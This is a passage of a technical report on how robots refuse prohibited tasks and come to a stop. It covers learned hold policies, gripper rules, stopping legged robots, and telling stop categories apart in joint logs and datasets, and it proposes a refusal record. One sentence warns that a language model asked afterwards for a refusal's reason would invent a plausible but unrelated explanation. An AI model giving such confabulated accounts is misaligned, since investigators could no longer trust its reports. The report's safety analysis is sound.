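| Basket tasks, early | 2.8 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Basket tasks, mid-task | 3.2 cm | 1.3 cm |

Some of this movement is unavoidable because the arm is already moving when the new policy takes over. The distance the object moved under the scripted hold is a rough measure of the unavoidable part, and SAFI moved the object about two to three times as far.

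The team extended the mid-task bowl runs from 220 to 440 steps (11 to 22 seconds). The average displacement with the scripted hold stayed at 2.4 cm. With SAFI it grew from 4.8 to 6.6 cm, so the learned hold was still creeping, and the completion rate rose from 6.9 to 9.4 per cent.

All of these completions came from one task, in which the bowl starts between the plate and a ramekin. The policy completed it in 11 of 40 runs within 220 steps and in 15 of 40 within 440. At step 440, the gripper was touching the bowl in only 13 runs. Under the scripted hold, the gripper never let go of the bowl and the robot never completed the task. Home return also got worse with time, completing one task in none of the runs by step 220 and in half of them by step 440.

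A refusal may have to last much longer than 22 seconds if the operator is in another room. The extended runs are too short to show whether the drift levels off, but they do show that a policy with a low completion rate after 11 seconds can still be failing slowly.

### SAFI as a trained category 2 stop

SAFI outwardly behaves like a category 2 stop, but like any hold command, it lasts only as long as the policy keeps renewing it. In a 220-step run, the policy has to output a hold command about 28 times.

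SAFI also lacks an independent monitor. In the extended bowl runs, the held object moved on average at least 1.8 cm after the first 11 seconds, by which time any braking should have ended. A monitor with the running example's 8 mm tolerance would often have cut the power. An integrator could avoid this by using the policy's first hold output only to request a rated stop.

This training may not be needed at all. On the study's tasks, the scripted hold performed at least as well as SAFI, and it uses no neural network. In the takeover test, something has to trigger the switch from the original policy to the edited one. On a real robot, the same trigger could start a category 2 stop instead.

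The reason to train the policy is that it can recognise the prohibited task from the instruction and the images, without a separate checker. SAFI would then matter most when no checker has raised an alarm, for example if a person gives the prohibited instruction while the robot is already carrying a bottle for another purpose. The edited policy also held from a normal start when Liu and colleagues paraphrased the instruction or made the images warmer in colour, but they tested these changes on only the three kitchen tasks and not after a takeover.

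Each edited policy had a single prohibition. A household robot would need many, and nobody has shown that a policy can learn 50 this way and still do its other work. The team also trained with one random seed, which is a serious gap because Jang and colleagues found large differences between seeds in the policies they trained to hold still.

The lack of tests on real arms matters for the hold in particular, because simulated grippers do not overheat and simulated bottles have no condensation on them. There is some evidence that refusal training can work outside a simulator. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on equal numbers of safe demonstrations and refusals, in which the arm approached the scene and then returned home. On a physical Franka arm, harmful completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent over five tasks, while success on the safe versions hardly changed.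 However, these trials did not include a takeover, and the arm withdrew instead of holding a load.

Tasks that fail the scripted-hold check would need a different target for the policy, such as setting the object down. The same training recipe could probably use such targets, but someone would first have to produce a safe lowering motion for each stage of the task.

### The gripper needs its own rule

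The stop categories don't specify what the gripper should do, so one robot can drop a bottle during a category 2 stop while another keeps its grip. Researchers who train or force a policy to hold have therefore chosen their own rules for the gripper.

| Hold | Gripper rule | Likely result with a bottle in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Gate by Jang and colleagues | Open | The bottle falls |
| Fine-tuning by Jang and colleagues | Keep the value in the training sample | Unknown, because every test began with an empty gripper |
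| HazardArena's wrapper | Open or leave unchanged | Depends on the setting |
| Hold training in *DeRail* | Stay open | Unknown, because no recording had a closed gripper |
| SAFI | Repeat the first gripper command of the chunk | The bottle stays in the gripper, except perhaps near release |

SAFI's rule has a weakness when the gripper changes state. Suppose a demonstration ends with a command to release the bottle over the rack. The chunk that starts at this command has "open" as its first gripper value, so its holding target keeps the arm still and opens the gripper. This is harmless if the bottle already stands on the rack, but if the bottle is still slightly above it, the target trains the policy to complete the prohibited task. This weakness might explain some of the runs in which the bowl left the gripper, although Liu and colleagues do not examine the cause.

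At the start of a grasp, though, holding can complete the prohibited task. From a chunk that begins with the command to close the gripper, the policy learns to keep the arm still and finish closing, so a robot that refuses at that moment still grasps the object it should leave alone. The tests do not include a half-closed gripper, because their earliest takeover comes ten steps after the closing command.

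A better rule would depend on what the gripper is doing. If it is empty, it can stop where it is. If it has a firm grip, it should keep the same force. If it is still closing and has not lifted anything, reopening it is usually safer. The rule needs a measurement, such as gripper width or motor current, because the last command does not show whether the gripper has caught the object.

The definition must also cover loss of power, since a monitor may cut power during the hold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, recommends a hazard analysis for each system that includes checking what supports the load. For a refusal, this means testing whether the gripper can hold the heaviest permitted object with its power off.

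Finally, somebody has to decide how the gripper releases the bottle. A robot that refuses halfway through a task may still be holding it when the operator gives it permitted work, and the demonstrations it learned from usually start with an empty gripper. Switching tasks is difficult even early on. In the *DeRail* tests, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 41.1 per cent of runs when the instruction changed after ten steps, and in 12.2 per cent when it changed after 25. The simplest procedure is for a person to take hold of the bottle, press a release button and send the arm home before giving the next instruction.

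## Legged robots, which can fall when power is cut

A fixed arm with working brakes normally stays in place when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "fail-passive", because the machine's safe state needs no energy. The stop categories depend on it, since cutting the torque is also the usual backup when a category 1 or 2 stop fails.

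A two-legged robot stays upright because its controller keeps adjusting its joints and foot placement. Without power it collapses or topples, perhaps onto the person whose approach caused the stop. A four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground is less likely to topple, but it still needs motor torque to hold up its body. Weston Robot's *Go1 Robot Dog*, a distributor's guide to a small quadruped, warns that the emergency stop cuts motor power and drops the robot to the ground.

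Stopping a walking robot also takes more than braking its joints. In a common simplified model, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moves at speed v has to place a foot a distance

v × √(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a height of 0.7 m, the distance is 27 cm at 1 m/s and 53 cm at 2 m/s. Freezing every joint at 1 m/s would tip the robot over its front foot unless that foot already reached far enough forward.

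A standing legged robot keeps moving slightly, and it may have to step to keep its balance if somebody bumps into it. A monitored standstill with a tight tolerance would treat that step as a fault, and if the monitor then cut the torque, the robot would fall.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested how well ordinary machine safety works with such a robot. They put a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid, in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 m, with a light curtain guarding the open side. The robot picked up a one-inch cube, carried it along a conveyor and put it down.

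The light curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to a safety-rated programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial control computer. The PLC sent the stop command over a wireless link using PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost, late or corrupted messages. A software controller on the robot's computer received the command and signaled the walking controller to halt the robot in a balanced stance. No relay or contactor could cut the motor power. The robot could not move again until somebody acknowledged the stop.

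| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless transmission | 30–39 ms (at most 192 ms before a timeout) |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s, using the 39 ms transmission time. A safety calculation should use the 192 ms timeout instead, which brings the total to 1.27 s.

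The difference affects where the light curtain can go. The standard formula multiplies the stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and adds an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the beams. Even at 1.1 s, the curtain must be at least 1.76 m from the hazard, more than the shorter side of the cell. At 1.27 s, the minimum is 2.03 m. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the required distance is larger unless the program keeps the robot away from that side.

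The team also interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or stopping the PLC, with three trials each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but they are consistent with a true fall rate of up to 22 per cent. Ding and colleagues left measuring stopping distance and false alarms to later work.

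### Category 1 or category 2?

Ding and colleagues write that the halt "tentatively" resembles category 1. It is clearly not category 0, because the motors stay on to slow the robot and keep it upright. The classification is tentative because nobody has verified how the internal controller stops the robot, or whether and when the power eventually goes off.

If the power stays on, this is a category 2 stop under IEC 60204-1, even though the braking resembles category 1. This matters because the emergency stop in this cell triggers the same halt, and an emergency stop may not end with the robot holding its position under power. The robot could comply by sitting down and then switching off, but the team did not test this.

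Engineers can certify the chain only up to the point where the stop command leaves the PLC. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop with the same structure, rated at 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. That chain ends in a pair of contactors that cut the power. The humanoid cell instead uses a wireless receiver on an unrated computer and the manufacturer's balance controller, and neither has a known failure rate. The team has not yet recalculated the rating of the detection and PLC stages for its own components, so even the certifiable part is not yet certified.

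This gap also limits the arrangement recommended for fixed arms, where an unrated policy or checker requests a rated stop. On the G1, rated components can carry the request, but the stop itself depends on the balance controller.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Stopping too abruptly can make a legged robot fall, and a robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step first. Two research groups have trained neural networks to estimate, from the robot's current state, whether a stop will work.

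Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, gave a G1 humanoid a fixed stopping routine that brings it to an upright stance with its arms in a preset pose. They recorded the robot fetching an object from a conveyor, replayed moments of the task in simulation, and ran the routine from each one to see whether the robot stopped safely. In their tests, most unsafe stops were collisions in which the legs stayed still and the arms hit something on the way to the preset pose. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

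On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments but also flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that the accuracy above 99 per cent they reached in simulation meets the requirements of SIL 2, but this does not follow, because a share of correctly classified states is not a failure rate per hour. At the setting they cite, the network also rejected 38 per cent of safe states. Three of the researchers later worked on the Siemens cell study, which takes the more cautious view that a monitor of this kind cannot by itself support a certified rating.

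Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, also trained the stopping behaviour. Their stop policy takes only the robot's joint and balance readings as input, not the task or instruction, so a prohibited request cannot influence it directly. Two other networks estimate whether the stop will succeed. The robot attempts an upright stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings (0.1 s). Otherwise the motors switch to damping, which slows the joints but does not hold the robot up.

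The stop policy succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from poses in recorded human motion. Long and colleagues also tried five motions on a real G1, 30 times each. The robot fell in 28 attempts with the hardest motion and in one to three attempts with each of the three easiest. For the remaining motion, they report two conflicting fall rates, 1 in 30 and 50 per cent.

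The decision rule prevents most failed attempts to stop upright, but it also damps many robots that could have stayed standing. In one set of 16,161 simulated stops, always trying to stop upright led to 797 falls. The rule allowed only 31 of those 797 attempts, but it sent the robot into damping in 1,491 cases where an upright stop would have worked. In total, 2,288 robots would probably have ended up on the ground with the rule, compared with 797 without it. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if a damped collapse does much less harm than a failed attempt to stay upright, which Long and colleagues did not measure.

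A legged robot that refuses a task can often avoid having to choose between stopping immediately and staying upright. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may be unable to stop at one moment but able to stop shortly afterwards if it keeps walking. An emergency stop cannot wait, but a robot that declines to fetch drain cleaner from across the room can usually take another step before it stops.

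### Sitting down before the power goes off

A legged robot can reach a state that is safe without power by first lowering itself to the ground. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* documentation for its four-legged robot Spot defines two stop levels. "CUT" removes motor power immediately, while "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" has the robot try to stop and sit down before the power goes off. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt power cut makes the robot drop and recommends having it sit first where possible.

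Sitting down and then cutting the power closely resembles a category 1 stop, except that the robot must reach a particular posture, not just zero speed, before the power is cut. Once Spot is lying on its body, losing power has little further effect. A robot on a staircase or beside a ledge may have nowhere suitable to sit, so the attempt can fail.

Devices that can stop Spot must check in with it regularly, and if one fails to, the robot cuts power to its motors. Stopping when a permission signal is lost is sensible for a fixed arm, but Spot can fall if the device is a laptop that crashes while the robot is walking.

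Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, that had an external safety controller and fell when communication failed. The company moved a safety PLC onto the robot and added a category 1 stop that also responds to lost communication. It announced both in March 2025, with a Performance Level d rating for the PLC's safety functions. The rating covers the component that commands the stop, so it does not establish how reliably Digit's legs carry it out. Digit's safety software and AI components had not yet received final third-party certification in June 2026, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Physical AI Full stack safety*.

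### Damping modes

Many legged robots respond to the emergency stop with damping. Each motor opposes motion with a torque proportional to the joint's speed:

torque = −k × speed

A larger damping gain k makes the joint give way more slowly. If a knee carries 40 N·m of load and k is 20 N·m per rad/s, the knee folds at about 2 rad/s, and the robot sinks instead of dropping. But the damping torque is zero when the joint is still, so damping can't hold the robot up. It also doesn't keep the robot from tipping over.

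Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes a damping mode for the company's four-legged RBQ, in which the joints resist motion but accept no position or torque commands. The manual instructs users to allow up to about 1 m for a safety-related stop on flat ground. Unitree says the remote-control emergency stop on its G1 humanoid also switches the robot to damping. For an ordinary shutdown of a humanoid, AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* recommends that at least two operators lower the robot to the ground so that it doesn't collapse, then switch it to damping and finally to zero torque.

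Damping does not fit the stop categories well. It differs from category 0 because the motors still produce torque, and from category 1 because nothing controls how the robot comes to rest.

### The standard in preparation

No published ISO standard covers legged industrial robots that can fall when power is cut. BSI, the British standards body, has published a case for a new standard on the grounds that the driverless truck standard excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not cover factories.

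The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots on legs or balancing wheels. A second part will cover complete installations. Like ISO 10218, the draft excludes hazards from dangerous loads and household robots, such as a humanoid in a home kitchen.

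In mid-2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, gave a publication target of about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. The requirements may change before publication, so developers cannot yet design a refusal to meet them.

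### Choosing a refusal for the body and the moment

A refusal that works for an arm may be wrong for a legged robot, and the right refusal may also depend on whether the robot is standing or walking. A humanoid that receives a prohibited instruction while standing can keep standing, but one in mid-stride should finish the step and halt when both feet are on the ground.

Standing is a good first response, but standing for an hour uses battery power, heats the motors and relies on a balance controller with no reliability rating. If nobody responds within a set time, the robot could sit down where the floor is clear and then switch off its motors. Sitting is a new movement, like returning an arm to its home position, so the robot has to check for people and objects below it.

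Kneeling is a compromise for a humanoid that cannot sit safely. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.7 to 0.35 m halves the energy of any later fall. The robot may still need torque at its hips to hold its torso upright, so kneeling alone does not make a power cut safe.

The arms need separate instructions. Many robots stop by moving to a preset whole-body pose, which could tip an open bottle or strike a conveyor, as in the simulations by Sun and colleagues. A humanoid that refuses a task should balance with its legs and keep its load level with its arms, unless the balance controller needs the arms to prevent a fall. Before it sits, it should put the load down or hand it over.

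### A sit-down and a fall in the log

During a controlled sit-down, the leg joints follow a commanded path, and the knee motors draw more current as the knees bend. If each leg carries 150 N, the thigh and shin are both 0.3 m long, and the hip stays above the ankle, the knee torque is 150 × 0.3 × sin(θ/2), where θ is the knee's bend angle. The torque grows from about 8 N·m at 20 degrees to 32 N·m at 90 degrees. It drops when the body comes to rest on the floor, and the current reaches zero only after the joints have stopped.

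| Event | Leg joints | Motor current | Tilt of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-down, then power cut | Follow commands | Rises, drops at ground contact, then goes to zero | Usually small |
| Power cut while standing | Fold without commands and stop abruptly | Zero | Varies |
| Damping | Fold more slowly, without commands | Opposes the motion and fades as the joints stop | Varies |
| Toppling with motors on | May hardly move before impact | Often spikes as the controller tries to recover | Grows until impact |

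Toppling is the hardest event to recognise from joint data because a robot can fall with its joints almost still. The log must also include the body's tilt, which an inertial sensor measures, and preferably its height. Long and colleagues treated a G1 as having failed if its base dropped below 0.36 m or tilted by more than 0.8 rad (46 degrees). The height limit alone could misclassify a seated robot as fallen. They did not record the robot's pose in their hardware trials, so they inferred falls from the outputs of the two prediction networks.

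The robot's final posture can also help distinguish a damping stop from a controlled sit-down. *Operation Basics*, a University of Melbourne laboratory guide to a robot dog, notes that a damping stop does not leave the robot in its normal prone position, so users have to reset it before it can stand again. A controlled sit-down should end with nearly the same joint angles every time.

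## Telling the stops apart in recorded joint data

An investigator reading a joint log after an incident has to infer the type of stop from the recorded motion. Four questions are enough to classify most recordings as a category 0, 1 or 2 stop, or as a hold from the start, in which the arm never moved.

### Four questions

| Question | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 | Hold from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
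| Velocity: did it follow a commanded ramp to zero? | No, the joint kept moving at zero current | Yes | Yes | It was zero throughout |
| Path: did the joints stay on the planned one? | Often not | Yes, unless each joint braked separately | Yes, unless each joint braked separately | The arm did not move |
| Current: did any flow after standstill? | No | Yes, until the power went off | Yes, for the whole hold | Yes |
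| Status: did a signal change? | Drive off, brake on | Stop active, then drive off | Stop or standstill active, drive still on | Often no change |

Telling whether a joint followed a commanded ramp requires the commanded velocity or the motor current as well as the measured velocity. In a category 0 stop, the brake slows the joint at a fairly steady rate once it engages, which looks much like a commanded ramp on a plot of speed alone. The log also has to record commands and measurements in separate channels. *Phoenix* (2026), which pools robot recordings from many sources for training, separates them because contact, control delay and motion limits can make the actual motion differ from the requested one.

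It is hard to check whether a learned policy's arm stayed on its planned path, because the policy plans only one action chunk ahead and a recording usually contains only the commands the robot carried out, not the rest of the chunk. If the planned motion was roughly straight in joint angles, the ratio of the joint speeds can stand in for the missing plan. In the earlier example, the shoulder turns at 1 rad/s and the elbow at 0.5 rad/s. If the arm brakes along its path, the shoulder keeps turning twice as fast as the elbow until both stop. If each joint brakes separately, the ratio changes and the elbow stops first.

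Motor current in a joint that carries weight distinguishes a category 1 stop from a category 2 stop. The base joint of most arms turns about a vertical axis, so gravity doesn't load it, and its current falls to nearly zero at standstill whether or not the drive is on.

A status signal records what the controller ordered, and the joint data record what the robot did, so the two are worth comparing. A mismatch, such as a signal for a controlled stop while a moving joint draws zero current, suggests a fallback to category 0.

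In joint data, a hold from the start looks the same as a robot waiting for work, so the investigator needs to know when the instruction arrived to identify one. The investigator also has to set a limit below which movement counts as none. Jang and colleagues used 5 cm at the gripper. Commands at the controller's limits, which Liu and colleagues counted separately, suggest that the policy was out of control before the stop.

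### The running example at 500 samples a second

The joint in the running example is lowering its load at 1 rad/s. At 500 samples a second, its category 0 stop covers 85 samples from the loss of torque to standstill. The speed rises by 0.008 rad/s per sample for the first 25 and then falls by 0.02 rad/s per sample for the other 60. The motor current is zero in all 85. An investigator who has the current recording can answer the velocity question from a few of these samples.

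Controlled braking lasts 100 samples, during which the speed falls by 0.01 rad/s per sample and the current stays at 2.25 times its holding value. The data for categories 1 and 2 differ only after the joint has stopped. With a one-second timer, the current in a category 1 stop stays at its holding value for another 400 samples and then drops to zero, while in a category 2 stop it remains at the holding value.

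The recording therefore has to run past the end of the motion. Two more seconds would be enough for a one-second timer.

### The same stops at 10 samples a second

Robot-learning recordings often have a much lower sampling rate. At 10 samples a second, only one or two samples fall within the braking period. The table shows the angle turned, assuming that one sample coincides with the start of the stop.

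| Time | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 rad | 0 rad | 0 rad |
| 0.1 s | 0.103 rad | 0.075 rad | 0.075 rad |
| 0.2 s | 0.127 rad | 0.100 rad | 0.100 rad |
| 0.3 s | 0.127 rad | 0.100 rad | 0.100 rad |

Without current or status channels, category 1 and category 2 stops look the same because their joint positions match at every sample. A higher sampling rate would hardly help. The positions would differ only if the motor lost power before the brake closed and the joint sagged slightly, which a well-timed brake prevents.

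Category 0 stands out in the table only because the speed, the deceleration and the start of the stop are all known. A different joint, turning at 1.05 rad/s and starting to brake under control at 10 rad/s² 0.07 s after a sample, would be recorded at 0.10 rad at the next sample and 0.13 rad at the one after that, the same as the category 0 stop to two decimal places. The rise in speed that distinguishes a category 0 stop lasts only 50 ms, so in half of all such stops it would fall entirely between two samples.

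The missing channels therefore matter more than the low sampling rate. If the log included motor current, even 10 samples a second would show the category 1 stop holding for eight samples and then losing its current. One sample would be enough to detect a status signal that stays on for the length of the stop.

### What the large datasets keep

People made most shared robot recordings to train policies and chose the channels for that purpose. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes 76,000 successful demonstrations that people gave by remotely controlling Franka arms in 564 settings. The recordings have 15 samples a second, so the category 0 stop in the example would span two or three samples and a controlled stop would span three.

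The channels available in DROID depend on the version of the dataset. According to the project's download guide, *Exploring the Dataset*, the training version includes measured joint positions and commanded joint positions and velocities, but no fields for motor current, torque or status. NVIDIA's *DROID* (2026), a conversion of the raw recordings, also has measured joint velocities and torques, but no status field.

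Torque can replace current only if it is motor torque. Some arms measure torque with a sensor on the load side of the gearbox, which still registers the arm's weight when the brake is holding it, so the reading would be the same after a category 1 and a category 2 stop. NVIDIA's field list has separate entries for computed and measured torque but doesn't specify the sensor's position, so an investigator would have to find that out first.

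In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded runs on 22 kinds of robot. To train shared models on data from nine of the robot arms, they reduced each arm's commands to seven numbers that describe the motion and opening of the gripper. They did not standardise whether those numbers are positions or velocities, or whether they are absolute or relative to the current pose. As a result, no single set of values means zero motion across the training data. The shared training format also omits the joint data an investigator would need to tell the stops apart.

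Many small laboratories and hobbyists use the dataset format of *LeRobot*, an open-source library. By September 2025, 2,200 contributors had shared more than 16,000 datasets in it (*LeRobot*, 2026). *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark that uses the format, stores camera images, eight numbers for the robot's state, eight for the command, the time and several index numbers at each step, but has no field for current or status.

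Whoever records the data makes this choice. The format does not require it, since NVIDIA's version of DROID uses the same format to store torques. A laboratory could add a status column in the same way.

| Dataset | Velocity question | Path question | Current question | Status question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, training version | Roughly, from positions and commands | Roughly | No | No |
| DROID, NVIDIA's version | Yes, but with two or three samples | Roughly | Perhaps, from torque | No |
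| Open X-Embodiment, shared training format | Depends on the robot | Only for the gripper | No | No |
| RADAR | Roughly, if the state includes joint angles | Roughly | No | No |

### Recordings that end in a stop

A stop usually spoils a demonstration, so whether any stops remain in the data depends on whether spoiled recordings are kept. Khazatsky and colleagues had data collectors mark each run as successful or unsuccessful. They released the successful runs along with about 16,000 unsuccessful ones, but did not count the unsuccessful ones in the size of the dataset.

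The failed runs are the most promising place to look for stops, but the failure label covers a dropped cup as well as an emergency stop. In NVIDIA's version of the dataset, the 14,268 failed runs share 52 task entries, while the 57,639 successful runs have 53,086. Most failed runs therefore probably have no instruction of their own, and without one nobody can tell whether the robot should have been doing the task.

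Other projects discard the failures. *VLA-OS* (2025) follows the cleaning method of *OpenVLA* (2024), replaying every LIBERO demonstration in the simulator and removing those that do not complete the task. *OpenVLA* dropped 307 of 2,000 demonstrations this way. *Physical Words* (2026) filters out unusually short recordings, frozen motion and runs with too many stationary steps. A recording of a robot that refused halfway through a task would fail the replay test and might fail all three *Physical Words* filters.

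Even a recording that is kept will not include the reason it ended. In DROID's training version, one flag marks the last step of a run, and another is true when a demonstration reaches its end. The models that O'Neill and colleagues trained can also output a command that ends the run. Both the flags and the command represent a finished task, and neither has an equivalent for a declined one.

### How removing motionless steps erases holds

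Developers remove motionless steps because policies trained on them can get stuck. OpenVLA's developers found that a policy that outputs one command at a time learned to copy the stationary steps and then froze indefinitely in certain poses. *Spa-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem with policies that stayed in the starting pose and never began the task. Its team removed 42,333 still frames from the beginnings of 1,176 recordings, an average of about 36 per recording.

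A refusal at rest consists entirely of still frames. Projects remove these frames from different parts of a recording, which affects which kinds of refusal are lost. Spa-Bench trims the start of each recording, which shortens any hold before the first movement. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which draws on 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, trims still stretches at both ends. This would remove a hold that follows a stop if the recording ended there, but would keep a pause in the middle of a task.

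*SCAP* (2026) goes further and removes near-still steps anywhere in the recording. A step counts as still if every joint turns by less than 0.0001 rad and the gripper's opening changes by less than 0.1 mm. The training target for each remaining step is the next remaining measured position. There is no separate command channel, so the velocity question can't be answered from the resulting data. *OSCAR* (2026), which trains a model to predict robot video, excludes recordings in which the arm never does anything, because they could teach the model to produce frozen images.

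The rule in openpi, an open-source package for training the π0 family of policies, has the clearest link to action chunks. openpi's *Training on DROID* attributes many of DROID's idle steps partly to the virtual-reality controls used to steer the arm. The default filter skips any step if the next chunk would be mostly idle. openpi's *make new droid idle filter default*, the code change that introduced this default, keeps stretches with at most seven idle steps in a row, because most policies for this robot carry out eight commands before computing new ones. Seven steps last just under half a second, so the filter removes at least part of any longer hold.

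Filtering out idle steps can turn a recorded refusal into a partial demonstration of the prohibited task. For example, an arm told to pour drain cleaner into a kettle might carry the bottle towards it for four seconds (60 steps at 15 samples a second), brake for three steps, then hold still for ten seconds (150 steps). After filtering, roughly the 60 steps of approach remain, paired with the instruction to pour. A policy trained on this recording would learn how to begin the task.

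The filters can also keep bad holds and delete good ones. In the hold training by Jang and colleagues, the arm with the worst drift moved about 0.27 mm per step. At a reach of 0.8 m, a single joint would have to turn about 0.0003 rad per step to produce that movement, three times SCAP's limit. SCAP's rule would therefore keep the drifting hold as useful motion and delete one that was properly still.

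In Daft's software tutorial *Motion Trimming for Physical AI*, trimming only the ends of a sample of about 1,000 DROID recordings removed 4.0 per cent of the frames, and removing every still frame removed 11.2 per cent. The difference, about 7 per cent of all frames, probably consists mostly of pauses during the task. Some of these pauses could be stops, but the sample's joint positions do not distinguish a stop from a person's hesitation at the controls. The tutorial also treats recordings in which the arm never moves as aborted takes, which it flags but does not trim.

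Part of the lost information can be recovered if the original timing survives. SCAP keeps the original frame numbers, timestamps and intervals for the steps that remain, so a ten-second gap between two neighbouring steps would show that the arm had stood still. If a project renumbers the frames and discards the old times, the joint appears to move without a pause.

### Status signals that settle the category

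A status signal can replace most of this detective work. The data-exchange standard OPC UA has a specification for robots that includes a type of record for protective stops. According to the OPC Foundation's *ProtectiveStopFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, each protective-stop function has three fields:

- Name: the manufacturer's own text label for the function
- Enabled: true if the function is currently supervising the robot
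- Active: true if the function has initiated a stop

The specification gives a door interlock as an example. In automatic mode the function is enabled, and opening the door makes it active. In manual mode it is disabled, so Active stays false even when the door is open. An investigator therefore has to read both fields, since a false Active value may mean only that the function was disabled.

The name field is the most useful of the three for identifying a refusal. If a robot had a separate protective-stop input for a checker that screens instructions, and the manufacturer listed that input as a separate function, the function's name could identify the checker as the source of the stop. The three fields don't include the stop category or the instruction, so the category would still have to come from the joint data and the instruction from the checker's log.

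Universal Robots' arms offer a more detailed record. The company's *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* describes an interface that can send robot, joint, tool and safety status to an outside program. The program receives only the fields it requests, so the log will lack safety status if the program didn't request it. The company's *Primary and Secondary Interfaces* shows that the robot's general state message also has fields for safety mode and safety status.

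The interface can provide all the data needed to answer the four questions. A client program by Zhuang lists target and actual values for joint position, speed and current, along with the safety mode. *RTDE background*, a third-party guide, recommends 500 samples a second only for a short list of fields and 125 for richer monitoring. At 125 samples a second, the controlled stop in the example would still span 25 samples.

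A log that keeps only the general signal for "stopped due to safety" does not show which kind of stop occurred. In *Safety_status_bits Signal Overview*, a thread on the company's user forum, someone describes a cell that kept reporting faults because of this signal, although its safety scanners had detected nobody. The reply explains that a second signal, such as one for a protective stop or a safeguard stop, should be on at the same time and identify the kind of stop.

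Another user, in *What are the values of robot safety_status in RTDE*, could not find what the safety status numbers meant and came across two contradictory lists. A log should therefore store the meaning of a status in words, or at least the robot's software version, because a bare number may be impossible to interpret years later.

Public data with such labels are scarce. UR3 CobotOps, a dataset from a small Universal Robots arm, marks protective stops alongside joint currents, speeds and temperatures. It could be used to test the question about joint current on real stops, but not the question about the path, because it has no joint positions. On these arms, "protective stop" can also mean that a limit was exceeded, so a researcher who wanted labelled examples of refusals would have to record them.

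### What the motion cannot show

Joint data can show how a robot stopped but not what caused the stop. As noted for category 1, a refusal and a tripped light curtain can leave the same trace. When they do, no classifier can recover the cause from that trace, however much training data it has.

Robots also often stand still when they are not refusing anything. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) deals with learned policies that get stuck and stop moving partway through a task, and OpenVLA's frozen policies had the same fault. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) describes a system that treats the task as settled once the joints have barely moved for eight consecutive steps. If its policy refused by holding still, the system would end the run as it does after a completed task.

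Camera images showing the context of a stop, such as a bottle in the gripper and a kettle below it, could make a refusal more plausible. But they would look much the same if the policy had frozen by accident while doing what it was told, so the robot has to record the refusal when it happens.

### A record for each refusal

None of the datasets and interfaces described above has a field for a declined task. The fields in the table are this report's proposal and do not come from any standard. The entries are invented and continue the drain cleaner example.

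| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | "Task declined", 14:03:07.412 | Separates the refusal from a fault, a pause or a finished task |
| Instruction and its source | "Pour the drain cleaner into the kettle", typed at the operator's panel | Lets a reader judge whether the refusal was right |
| Deciding component and reason | Instruction checker, version 2.1: corrosive liquid, kitchen container | Traces a wrong decision to the software that made it |
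| Score and threshold | 0.97, with a limit of 0.50 | Shows how close the decision was |
| Stop requested and stop performed | Category 2 requested, category 2 performed | Reveals a fallback to another category |
| Commands discarded | Last 5 of 16 in the chunk | Shows that the old task could not resume by itself |
| Gripper and load | Closed, holding a bottle | Tells the next person what the arm is carrying |
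| Release | Shift supervisor, 14:05:40, instruction cleared | Shows who ended the refusal and how |

The time of a refusal has to come from the same clock as the joint log. If the checker runs on a separate computer whose clock is two seconds off, a refusal could appear to follow the stop it caused. If both logs record a shared signal, such as the controller receiving the stop request, an investigator can correct the difference afterwards.

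A component outside the policy should write the record, but a policy trained to hold still may refuse without leaving a record. In that case the controller could record the instruction, the time and the commands' drop to zero, but it should leave the reason blank. A language model asked to fill in the reason later would give a plausible explanation that might be unrelated to what the policy computed.

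The software should also log each instruction it checks and allows, and regularly record that the checker is still running, perhaps every few seconds. Otherwise, a log without refusals could mean either that every instruction was harmless or that the checker had crashed. The log will contain what people typed or said near the robot, so whoever keeps it needs rules on access and deletion.

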